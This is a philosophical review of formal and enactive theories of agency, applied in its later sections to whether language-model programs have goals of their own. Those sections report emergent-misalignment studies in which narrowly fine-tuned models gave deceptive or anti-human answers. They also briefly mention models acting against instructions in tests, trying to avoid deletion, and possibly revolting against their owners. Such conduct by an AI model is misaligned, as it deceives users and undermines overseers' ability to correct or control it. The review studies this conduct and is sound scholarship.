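Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by listing which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by naming a goal and assuming that the system mostly does what best achieves it. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground would leave its parabolic path unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, contains a network that can choose good moves just by reacting to the position. Saying that this network wants to win at go is much shorter than describing it as a device, which would take a huge list of numbers.

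An observer doesn't usually know which mechanism or goal to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over many. Each goal gives the observed behaviour a certain probability, and the weighted average of these probabilities is M_g. The corresponding average for mechanisms is M_d. If the observer starts by thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

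Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 0.02 if goals explain it and 0.005 if mechanisms do. An observer who began by thinking the system was as likely to be an agent as not would now put the probability that it is an agent at 0.02 / 0.025, or 0.8. The same behaviour would lead an observer who began by thinking that only one system in ten was an agent to a probability of 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0045), or about 0.31.

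Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze containing four coloured balloons and a triangle that the experimenter could steer. The devices reacted only to their last move and to what was in the square ahead. With four possible responses to each of 24 situations, there were about 10¹⁴ possible rules. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and took the quickest route to it, apart from occasional mistakes. The scores below are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

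| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better described as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
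| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The triangle that headed for two balloons gets an agent score of 30.3 if the observer allows for agents that change their minds. Otherwise, the same path gets a score of 92.1, and the triangle counts as a device.

The method can also rank one description above the other when both are poor, as it does with the random moves. An observer who gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would score about 138.6, which is better than either description.

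If a device description can be any computer program, it can include a program that plans how to reach a goal. Describing the system as an agent then shortens the description by at most the length of that planning program, however long one watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing device descriptions for the computing time they need. But agent descriptions would not be penalized for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for example by counting the length of each goal's description twice. In borderline cases, the result could then depend on a penalty set by hand. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

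### Consistent beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether an interpretation of a system is consistent with its internal workings, rather than how well it predicts the system's behaviour. They assume that we already know those workings, which they admit is a strong assumption. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard kind of problem in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible in a world it can't fully observe.

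To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, one makes up a world with hidden states, says how the machine's actions change them and what inputs they cause, and assigns rewards. One also translates each internal state of the machine into a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state. Biehl and Virgo then require two things:

- whenever an input arrives, the machine must move to an internal state that stands for the belief Bayes' rule recommends;
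- in every internal state, the machine's output must be the best action for collecting reward, given the belief that the state stands for.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. They interpret the number as the probability that a hidden switch, which is either in position 1 or in position 2, is in position 1. (The switch is only a way of picturing the two hidden states.) At 0, the machine is certain of position 2, and it outputs action 1. According to the made-up world, this action leaves the switch in either position with equal probability, and input 1 then arrives with probability 1/5 in position 1 and 3/5 in position 2. If input 1 arrives, the probability of position 1 should be

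(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4

The machine's own formula, which has no term for a switch, also changes the machine's number from 0 to 0.25. The formula matches Bayes' rule in the other cases too, and the machine's outputs follow a rule already known to be optimal for this problem.

The made-up world doesn't have to resemble the machine's real surroundings. Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs be consistent, since an agent can reason well from a false picture of the world. The machine never observes the rewards, because they exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo therefore define an agent as a system together with an interpretation, so one machine can be part of several agents.

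Consistency alone rules out very few interpretations. One can interpret any machine that works without randomness, such as a thermostat, as having perfect knowledge of an imaginary world that always copies its internal state, and as wanting to do exactly what it does in each state. This interpretation meets both requirements, but it is useless. Rejecting it requires a further standard, such as simplicity or predictive power. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops a related approach that ignores internal states and interprets only a system's outward behaviour. That approach is easier to apply when nobody can inspect a system's internal workings, but it doesn't check interpretations against them.

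### A mouse on ice

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what an agent would do if it wanted to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue that observing what a system does is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

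"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and by choosing left it gets the cheese with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, these two probabilities swap, and the mouse should choose left once it has had enough trials to learn this. If it does, the experimenter has evidence that it was choosing right in order to get the cheese.

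A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch on in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat passes when it is considered together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning. A training process counts as an agent because it adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy usually doesn't count if it can no longer change. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The same seems true of the sphex wasp, which can't learn that its plan is failing but belongs to a species that could evolve a better one.

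The test also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model leaves out what the mouse really wants, the method labels a cause of that outcome as the goal instead. Kenton and colleagues say that a choice of variables is a frame for modelling the system, and that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reports that their method can find an agent in only one of two essentially identical versions of a model, which differ only in whether they include extra variables for how the ordinary ones depend on one another. The paper proposes a measure of goal-directedness that comes in degrees and doesn't need these extra variables.

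### Abel and colleagues' frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the remark about frames to agency as a whole. They work on reinforcement learning, most of them at Google DeepMind. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions but split normativity into having a goal and adapting behaviour to it, which gives four. To decide whether a system meets these conditions, they argue, someone must make four choices, which together form a reference frame:

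| Condition | What the frame must supply |
|---|---|
| Being an individual | A boundary between the system and everything else |
| Being the source of its actions | Something to judge causes by, such as a set of causal variables |
| Having a goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones |
| Adapting | A rule for which changes in behaviour count |

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They conclude that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference, much as speed is in physics. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof for later work.

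On individuality, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person feels her way with a stick, the stick may count as part of her or her surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, one could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only around the network's last few layers. Nan Jiang showed that this choice changes important quantities, including which policy is best.

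But this shows only that different systems have different properties. A bicycle weighs more with its lock than without it, but its weight without the lock isn't a matter of perspective. Abel and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They concede that choosing a boundary might seem to be choosing which system to discuss, and they say their case doesn't rest on this condition alone. They also don't show that every boundary is equally good. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that observers can draw boundaries in many ways, which is why they look for one that the system itself produces. Under the first clause of their definition, the stick isn't part of the person, because her metabolism doesn't need it. However, the definition has no rule for choosing among overlapping loops of processes, so Abel and colleagues may be right that somebody has to choose in those cases.

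To illustrate the source of action, Abel and colleagues compare a wall hit by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings. The energy and cause of the wall's fall come from the ball and its operator, whereas the flapping comes from the bird. They cite Kenton and colleagues to show that such judgments depend on the choice of variables. Much of that dependence could be ordinary error. A map that leaves out a river may mislead a traveller about where the water comes from, but the river's existence doesn't depend on the map. Kenton and colleagues seem to view missing variables this way, since they describe cases where a goal exists "in reality" but the model omits it. The pair of nearly identical models is better evidence for Abel and colleagues because neither model leaves out a relevant fact, though the pair may only show that the test needs repair.

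### Trivial goals and trivial changes

The argument about goals is the strongest of the four. The behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees is consistent with the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock's behaviour is consistent with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues connect this with a classic result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no action is better than any other, so every possible behaviour is optimal and no experiment can rule that reward out. Researchers exclude such answers by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, and Abel and colleagues say that this principle is part of the frame of reference.

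A rock's behaviour and a bacterium's behaviour both fit a reward function that makes everything worth zero. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers goals from behaviour. It is less of a problem for Barandiaran and colleagues, who reject behaviour as a sufficient basis for identifying agents and look at the mechanisms that produce it. Unlike a rock, a bacterium must keep doing certain things or it will fall apart.

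Abel and colleagues could answer that this only replaces one principle with another, since someone still has to decide that continued existence is the standard of success. Villalobos and Ward's objection about the candle flame is similar. The best reply to it is that a bacterium, unlike a flame, regulates itself, which leads to the last condition.

Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Whether a thermostat adapts, for example, depends on which changes one decides to count. Its output changes when the room cools, but its response to any given temperature is always the same.

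The disagreement here is about the meaning of a word. Di Paolo defines adaptivity in relation to the limits within which a system can survive. Under that definition, whether a cell regulates itself in this way is a fact about the cell. An observer who chooses another definition does not change how well the cell finds sugar.

### Relative to a frame or to a definition

In physics, two people can agree on what "speed" means and still assign different speeds to the same train, because one is sitting on it and the other is standing on the platform. A simple rule converts one speed into the other. In Abel and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the frames often differ because people mean different things by "goal" or "adapt". By that standard, being a planet is also frame-dependent, since astronomers changed the definition in 2006 and Pluto no longer met it. Pluto itself didn't change, and few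 people would conclude that planets exist only relative to an observer.

The conclusion is also stronger than the claims that support it. Abel and colleagues say that the source of action depends on the variables in *some* cases, that adaptivity depends on the frame for *many* systems, and that goals do so for *nearly all*. All reasonable frames might therefore agree about some systems. They may agree that a person planning a holiday is an agent and that a stone isn't. A system that fails even one condition isn't an agent, so two frames could disagree about whether the stone has a goal and still both imply that it isn't an agent, if they agree that it never adapts.

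Abel and colleagues ask how to choose a frame, and suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a principle for choosing the one that predicts or explains most. But if some frames are better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary. Many systems might have one best frame, and calling their agency frame-dependent would then make little practical difference. Their argument is most convincing for borderline systems such as thermostats, where people use frames that give different answers and there is no obvious reason to prefer one.

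### What nobody chooses

The obvious enactive reply is that someone must choose the frame. If that person's agency depends on another frame, someone must choose that one too, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues use this kind of regress to defend individuality. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) restates the regress and prefers an account in which the agent itself determines its action. It argues that the intentional stance doesn't explain how an action starts, and neither does a simple loop between agent and environment, in which each event has an earlier cause on the other side.

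The regress isn't decisive against Abel and colleagues. A train has a speed relative to the sun even if nobody ever calculates it, and they could say that agency can likewise be relative to a frame nobody has chosen. But their frame has to identify *meaningful* goals, and their main suggestion for doing this is to ask how useful it is to describe the system as having a goal. A description is useful only to someone who wants something, so the theory seems to require an agent whose wants don't depend on a further description.

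The objection that Dennett's intentional stance doesn't explain how actions start is weaker. He offers the stance as a way of recognising agents and predicting their behaviour, which need not include such an explanation, just as a good test for influenza need not explain how the virus evolved.

A better enactive reply starts from what organisms need. A bacterium sealed in a drop of water without food will eventually stop moving and decay, whatever boundary, variables or goals an observer prefers. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) restates Barandiaran and colleagues' view that a system's norms come from the process that makes it an individual. If so, an observer can discover these norms but doesn't supply them.

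Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to separate the two more formally, though they don't discuss Abel and colleagues. Observers simplify a system by describing it with a few large-scale variables, such as its temperature. Horibe and Suzuki think that some systems also do this for themselves. A cell's chemistry reduces a great many molecular events to a few signals, and those signals then control what the molecules do. To be an agent, a system must both summarise itself in this way and be controlled by the summary. Its organisation must also come from its own activity and not from somebody's design. Their results include:

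| System | Does it summarise its own state? | Does the summary control it? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | No |
| Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed | No | Yes, the angle of its arms moves the valve | No |
| Braitenberg vehicle, a robot with sensors wired straight to its motors | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, minimally |
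| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the greatest degree |

The governor illustrates how difficult it is to judge whether a system is an agent without relying on an observer's point of view. Horibe and Suzuki say that the governor doesn't compress any information, but they also call the angle of its arms a large-scale variable that controls the valve. That angle reflects the speed of the whole engine in a single number, so another observer could reasonably call it a summary.

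The bacterium *E. coli* prepares for a shortage of oxygen when the temperature rises, because the two usually occur together. When experimenters reversed the connection, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this as a sign that the response belongs to the bacterium's own organisation and not to an observer's description. But the change took generations, so evolution produced it, much as designers adapt the thermostat in Kenton and colleagues' example. Horibe and Suzuki need a reason to treat a response shaped by evolution as the organism's own while treating one shaped by a designer as dependent on an observer.

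*Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, a paper from within the enactive debate, suggests a compromise. It separates autonomy from agency and argues that agency in particular is closely tied to the observer and to how the observer frames what is happening. One could then hold that a bacterium maintains itself whatever anyone thinks, but that crediting it with an action requires someone to pick out an episode and say what the bacterium was doing. One biologist may say that it swam towards sugar, and another that it tumbled eleven times. Both descriptions can be right, and the bacterium's need for sugar doesn't depend on which one is used.

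## Language models as a test of the requirements

A thermostat has neither a metabolism nor complicated behaviour, so it is a poor test of which matters for agency. Programs built on large language models are a better test because they can carry out long and varied tasks but are not alive.

A language model receives text broken into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, engineers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts human writing well. They usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again.

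### Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions of the 2009 definition to ChatGPT. They conclude that it fails the conditions of individuality and normativity and partly fails that of interactional asymmetry.

To be an individual, a system must at least sustain itself. ChatGPT relies on people to keep it running, and its activity doesn't affect it directly, since answering a question leaves its weights unchanged. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say whether the system would be the text being processed, the network that processes it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

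ChatGPT doesn't meet the normativity requirement because it isn't precarious and doesn't set its own goals. Engineers choose the loss function that measures its errors during training, and that function has no role once the model is in use. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find a mistake in its earlier answer when asked, but never "realizes" the mistake unprompted.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a more qualified conclusion about asymmetry. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and its output then follows from that prompt, apart from some randomness, like a ball rolling downhill. But each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so they accept that models can partly escape this reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape they roll through".

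Barandiaran and Almendros's point about mistakes is weaker now than when they made it. Programs based on language models now debug software over many steps, in which each repair may reveal a new fault, and nobody has to point the faults out. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that an error message is also a prompt, and that a program checking its work against someone else's tests hasn't set the standard itself. That seems right, but it means their case depends on where the standard comes from, not on whether the program notices mistakes, so better performance wouldn't change their conclusion.

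### What the individual would be

People who think language models have something like minds disagree about which thing has one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review several candidates, most of them from the philosopher David Chalmers. The table also includes programs that companies sell as "agents".

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that the network's design and weights define | It is abstract, and it behaves very differently in different conversations |
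| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | One conversation may use several machines, and one machine may handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model running on one conversation, on whatever hardware | The company may switch models partway through |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another | It may combine models with quite different internal states |
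| Character | A stable set of apparent beliefs, values and traits | It may be only a role |
| Program with tools and memory | A model plus the software that stores its notes and carries out its commands | People can replace any part of it, including the model |

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and he ties these quasi-agents to threads. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, reports his comparison with an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world yet reliably holds what customers put in it. The comparison gives good reason to think that a real thing need not be in one place, but it doesn't show that such a thing is an agent, since a shopping cart isn't one.

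The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the transcript to connect them. Beckmann and Butlin object that this overlooks the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model computes and stores for each token and can use when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens.

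Some of these links carry something like a plan. Researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a pattern of activity representing "rabbit" had appeared before it wrote the first word. If Anthropic had switched models after "His hunger", the new model would have received those two words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

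Birch can still partly answer this. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the stored vectors from the transcript. The same model produces almost exactly the same vectors, so the plan for "rabbit" reappears. The transcript therefore carries the conversation from one machine to the next, though only a model with the right weights can recover the plan from it.

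Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the mind lies outside the model, in a character that arises between the user and one or more models as each side predicts what the other will do. They apply Dennett's test of whether attributing mental states makes behaviour easier to predict. Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*, fails this test because nobody needs to attribute beliefs to a volleyball to predict what it will do, whereas nobody can in practice predict a conversation with a chatbot from the chatbot's arithmetic.

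An example from Keeling and Street shows how a character could pass part of this test without having a mind. Roberta and Callum are playing *Dungeons and Dragons* as a ruthless queen and a rambling bard. Knowing what the queen wants helps explain the game, but Roberta's and Callum's minds explain it more simply, so there are two minds at the table, not four. One could likewise say that the model has a mind and merely plays the chatbot's character. Keeling and Street reject this reading. It is harder to defend than in Roberta's case, because a model behaves so differently across conversations that it is difficult to attribute one coherent set of wants to it.

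These arguments are about which thing has beliefs and desires. Barandiaran and Almendros ask instead which thing keeps itself going, and most of the candidates do badly by that standard. The weights are a file, which does nothing to keep itself going. A virtual instance looks more promising, since each step of a conversation makes the next one possible. But unlike a candle flame, a conversation can be left for a month and then resumed, because the transcript doesn't run down in the meantime.

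The character is probably the best candidate for an individual on enactive terms. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a self-sustaining network of habits can be an individual, as in Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robots. A language model predicts each token from the text so far, so text in a character's voice makes more of it likely. But training has already established the chatbot's usual character, which would appear in a new conversation even if someone deleted all the old ones. Unlike a habit, it doesn't depend on being repeated.

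### Perceiving and acting with tools

Even a plain chatbot is an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition, since it receives typed text and displays a reply. The description is more useful when the model has tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or a program that runs code. The model produces a command, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input, so the perception-action loop runs without a person in it. For example, if the model writes a line of faulty code, the error message affects what it produces next.

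Barandiaran and Almendros describe other additions, including stored notes, written plans, instructions to check earlier output, and groups of models that evaluate one another's work. They compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep track of what he's doing. They accept that such additions increase a model's share of interactional asymmetry. For instance, a program that installs new software changes what its later commands can do, which is at least similar to the modulation the 2009 definition requires.

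Barandiaran and Almendros still describe the model as reactive, partly because they think it has no internal state. The "rabbit" example counts against this, since the stored vectors are a state in the ordinary sense and they influenced several words in advance. Needing a prompt doesn't show that a system only reacts either, since a migrating bird also needs a trigger. They can reply that the bird's response serves the bird, whereas the program's response serves whoever wrote the prompt, but this difference concerns norms rather than asymmetry.

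### How long the tasks are

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. It gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent based on GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, this agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

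METR says explicitly that the horizon is not the time a system can work unaided. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, so a task that takes an expert two hours may take an agent much less. METR doesn't publish the agents' actual times, because they vary too much with the setup. A program can also run for weeks without earning enough to cover its costs, as the OpenLife agents did.

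Neither kind of duration shows that a system has intrinsic goals. In METR's tests, people choose the task and decide what counts as success, and software scores most of the results. METR runs each task six separate times, and a failed run neither harms the model nor affects the other runs. A thermostat can work unaided for decades and a bacterium may divide within the hour, but on Froese and Ziemke's view only the bacterium has goals of its own.

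Longer and more varied tasks matter more to someone who follows Dennett, because they strengthen the case for describing a program in terms of a goal. A list of everything the program did during a long repair would be enormous, while "it was trying to fix the login page" is short and predicts much of it. Whether a goal is anything more than a good description of this kind is part of the same dispute about observers and frames.

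METR's tasks also leave out much of what people do at work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A new employee often has to work out what needs doing, which is closer to having a goal than carrying out a well-specified task is. But working out what needs doing is also an ability, and a program could become good at finding useful work for its owner without having anything to gain from it.

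### Three claims about a model's goals

Someone who says a language model has goals of its own might mean that training gave it a goal, that it pursues a goal nobody intended, or that its existence depends on its own activity. The evidence for these claims is very different.

Training arguably gives models goals. The pattern for "rabbit" formed before the model wrote the line, guided its choice of words and helped produce the ending the pattern represented. Beckmann and Butlin say that the pattern therefore meets essential requirements for an intention. They also report that Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks its preferences among tasks. When the model plays its usual assistant character, activity along this direction is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. Butlin has argued separately that language models can form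 something like desires. On his account, which emphasizes learning, an artificial agent wouldn't need a metabolism.

Opposition to this also comes from outside the enactive approach. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. This may be compatible with the "rabbit" result, because a system could plan to end a line with "rabbit" without intending to tell anyone about a rabbit.

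Barandiaran and Almendros attribute the appearance of purpose to the training data. They call a model's output "purpose-structured", because the model learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. This plausibly explains where the structure came from. But people also learn many of their purposes from others, so the origin alone doesn't show that the model lacks goals. If a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and directs behaviour towards it, some models probably have goals.

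The best evidence for a goal that nobody intended comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far beyond that task. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then often gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code did not. In a similar experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan, a model trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files said it would invite Hitler to dinner.

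Later studies traced this to a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a villainous character. Researchers could produce the behaviour by adding activity along this direction and suppress it by subtracting activity. Gilg and colleagues' measure of preference also changed with the character, coming to show a strong preference for phishing emails. So if these are goals, they seem to belong more to the character than to the weights, which contain both the villain and the helpful assistant.

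Language models have also sometimes acted against their instructions in tests. This is some evidence that they pursue goals nobody intended, although misread or conflicting instructions can cause the same behavior. The behavior doesn't show that a model's existence depends on what it does.

Unintended goals don't fit neatly into the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic goals. No designer or user assigned the villain's aims to the model, so they aren't clearly extrinsic. They arise from the model's organisation, but that organisation doesn't sustain itself, so they aren't intrinsic in Froese and Ziemke's sense either. An enactivist can answer that a goal doesn't become a system's own just because nobody chose it. A thermostat with a faulty part might hold a room at 30 degrees when nobody wanted that temperature, but reaching 30 matters no more to the thermostat than reaching 20 did.

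The claim that a model's existence depends on its own activity has the least support. A model does not have to do anything to prevent its own decay, because its weights can be stored on a disk indefinitely. Its answers do affect how long it stays in use, since companies withdraw models that customers dislike, but a company can bring a withdrawn model back.

A model that tried to avoid deletion wouldn't change this. It might have learned this behavior from human writing, in which people usually want to go on living. Self-preservation would then be one of its goals, perhaps an unintended one, even though the file stays intact without any effort from the model. Beckmann and Butlin mention Leonard Dung and Christopher Register's proposal that, if language models are concerned for their own welfare, this concern should help determine which thing we count as the individual. For Jonas, by contrast,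 an organism is concerned about itself because it must keep acting to exist.

Defenders of artificial agency can fairly object that the enactive conditions misclassify some systems. Under them, a bacterium that tumbles at random until its food supply improves is an agent, but a program that forms a plan, discovers that it doesn't work and tries another is not. Someone who leaves such a program running overnight needs to know what it is aiming at, because that determines what she will find in the morning, but it makes no difference to her whether the program had anything to lose.

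The enactivist can agree with all of this and still say something is missing. If she deletes the night's work and resets the program, she loses that work, but it is hard to name anything the program loses. Barandiaran and Almendros also worry that calling such systems agents misplaces the responsibility of the people who choose the training data, the feedback and the task. On the evidence so far, language models can have goals in the sense that matters for predicting and controlling them, but not goals that come from having to keep themselves in existence.

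### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations, which machines carry out but people define, from actions, which an agent defines for itself. Adding up a bill is an operation when a calculator does it and an action when a waiter does it. They use "task" for anything that can be described as both. They class a language model as an automaton rather than dismissing it as a mere text predictor, because it can carry out long series of operations without supervision but doesn't define its own identity or norms.

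Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" because it can hold a conversation and because it stands between its users and the mass of human writing it learned from. They also call it a "library-that-talks". The philosopher Luciano Floridi had described such systems as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse this description, calling them collective intelligence without agency.

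Barandiaran and Almendros think that the user supplies part of the conversation partner, which they call a phantom. People can hold an imaginary conversation with an absent friend by filling in the friend's side, and they do something similar with ChatGPT, except that its replies come from outside. Keeling and Street also think that the partner arises between the user and the model, but they conclude that it may well have a mind. They reach a different conclusion because they rely on Dennett's view that a sufficiently useful pattern is enough for a mind, though they say they are not trying to prove that view.

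Barandiaran and Almendros expect language models to change human agency even if the models have none. Suppose a writer's software keeps suggesting the end of her sentence, and she accepts a suggestion because it is what she was about to say, or close to it. The sentence feels like hers although she didn't write all of it. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly in her and partly in her exchange with the software. The software differs from a notebook, which can store her thoughts but can't suggest the next one.

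None of this rules out artificial agents in future. Tomczyk suggests that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever made one, would function just like a living organism without being biologically alive. Barandiaran and Almendros see no reason why digital systems could not develop agency of their own, though they think this would take a different organisation, not just a larger model. They warn that such a system could adopt its owner's norms but could also revolt against them, and suggest that current models' lack of genuine agency may be a safety feature.
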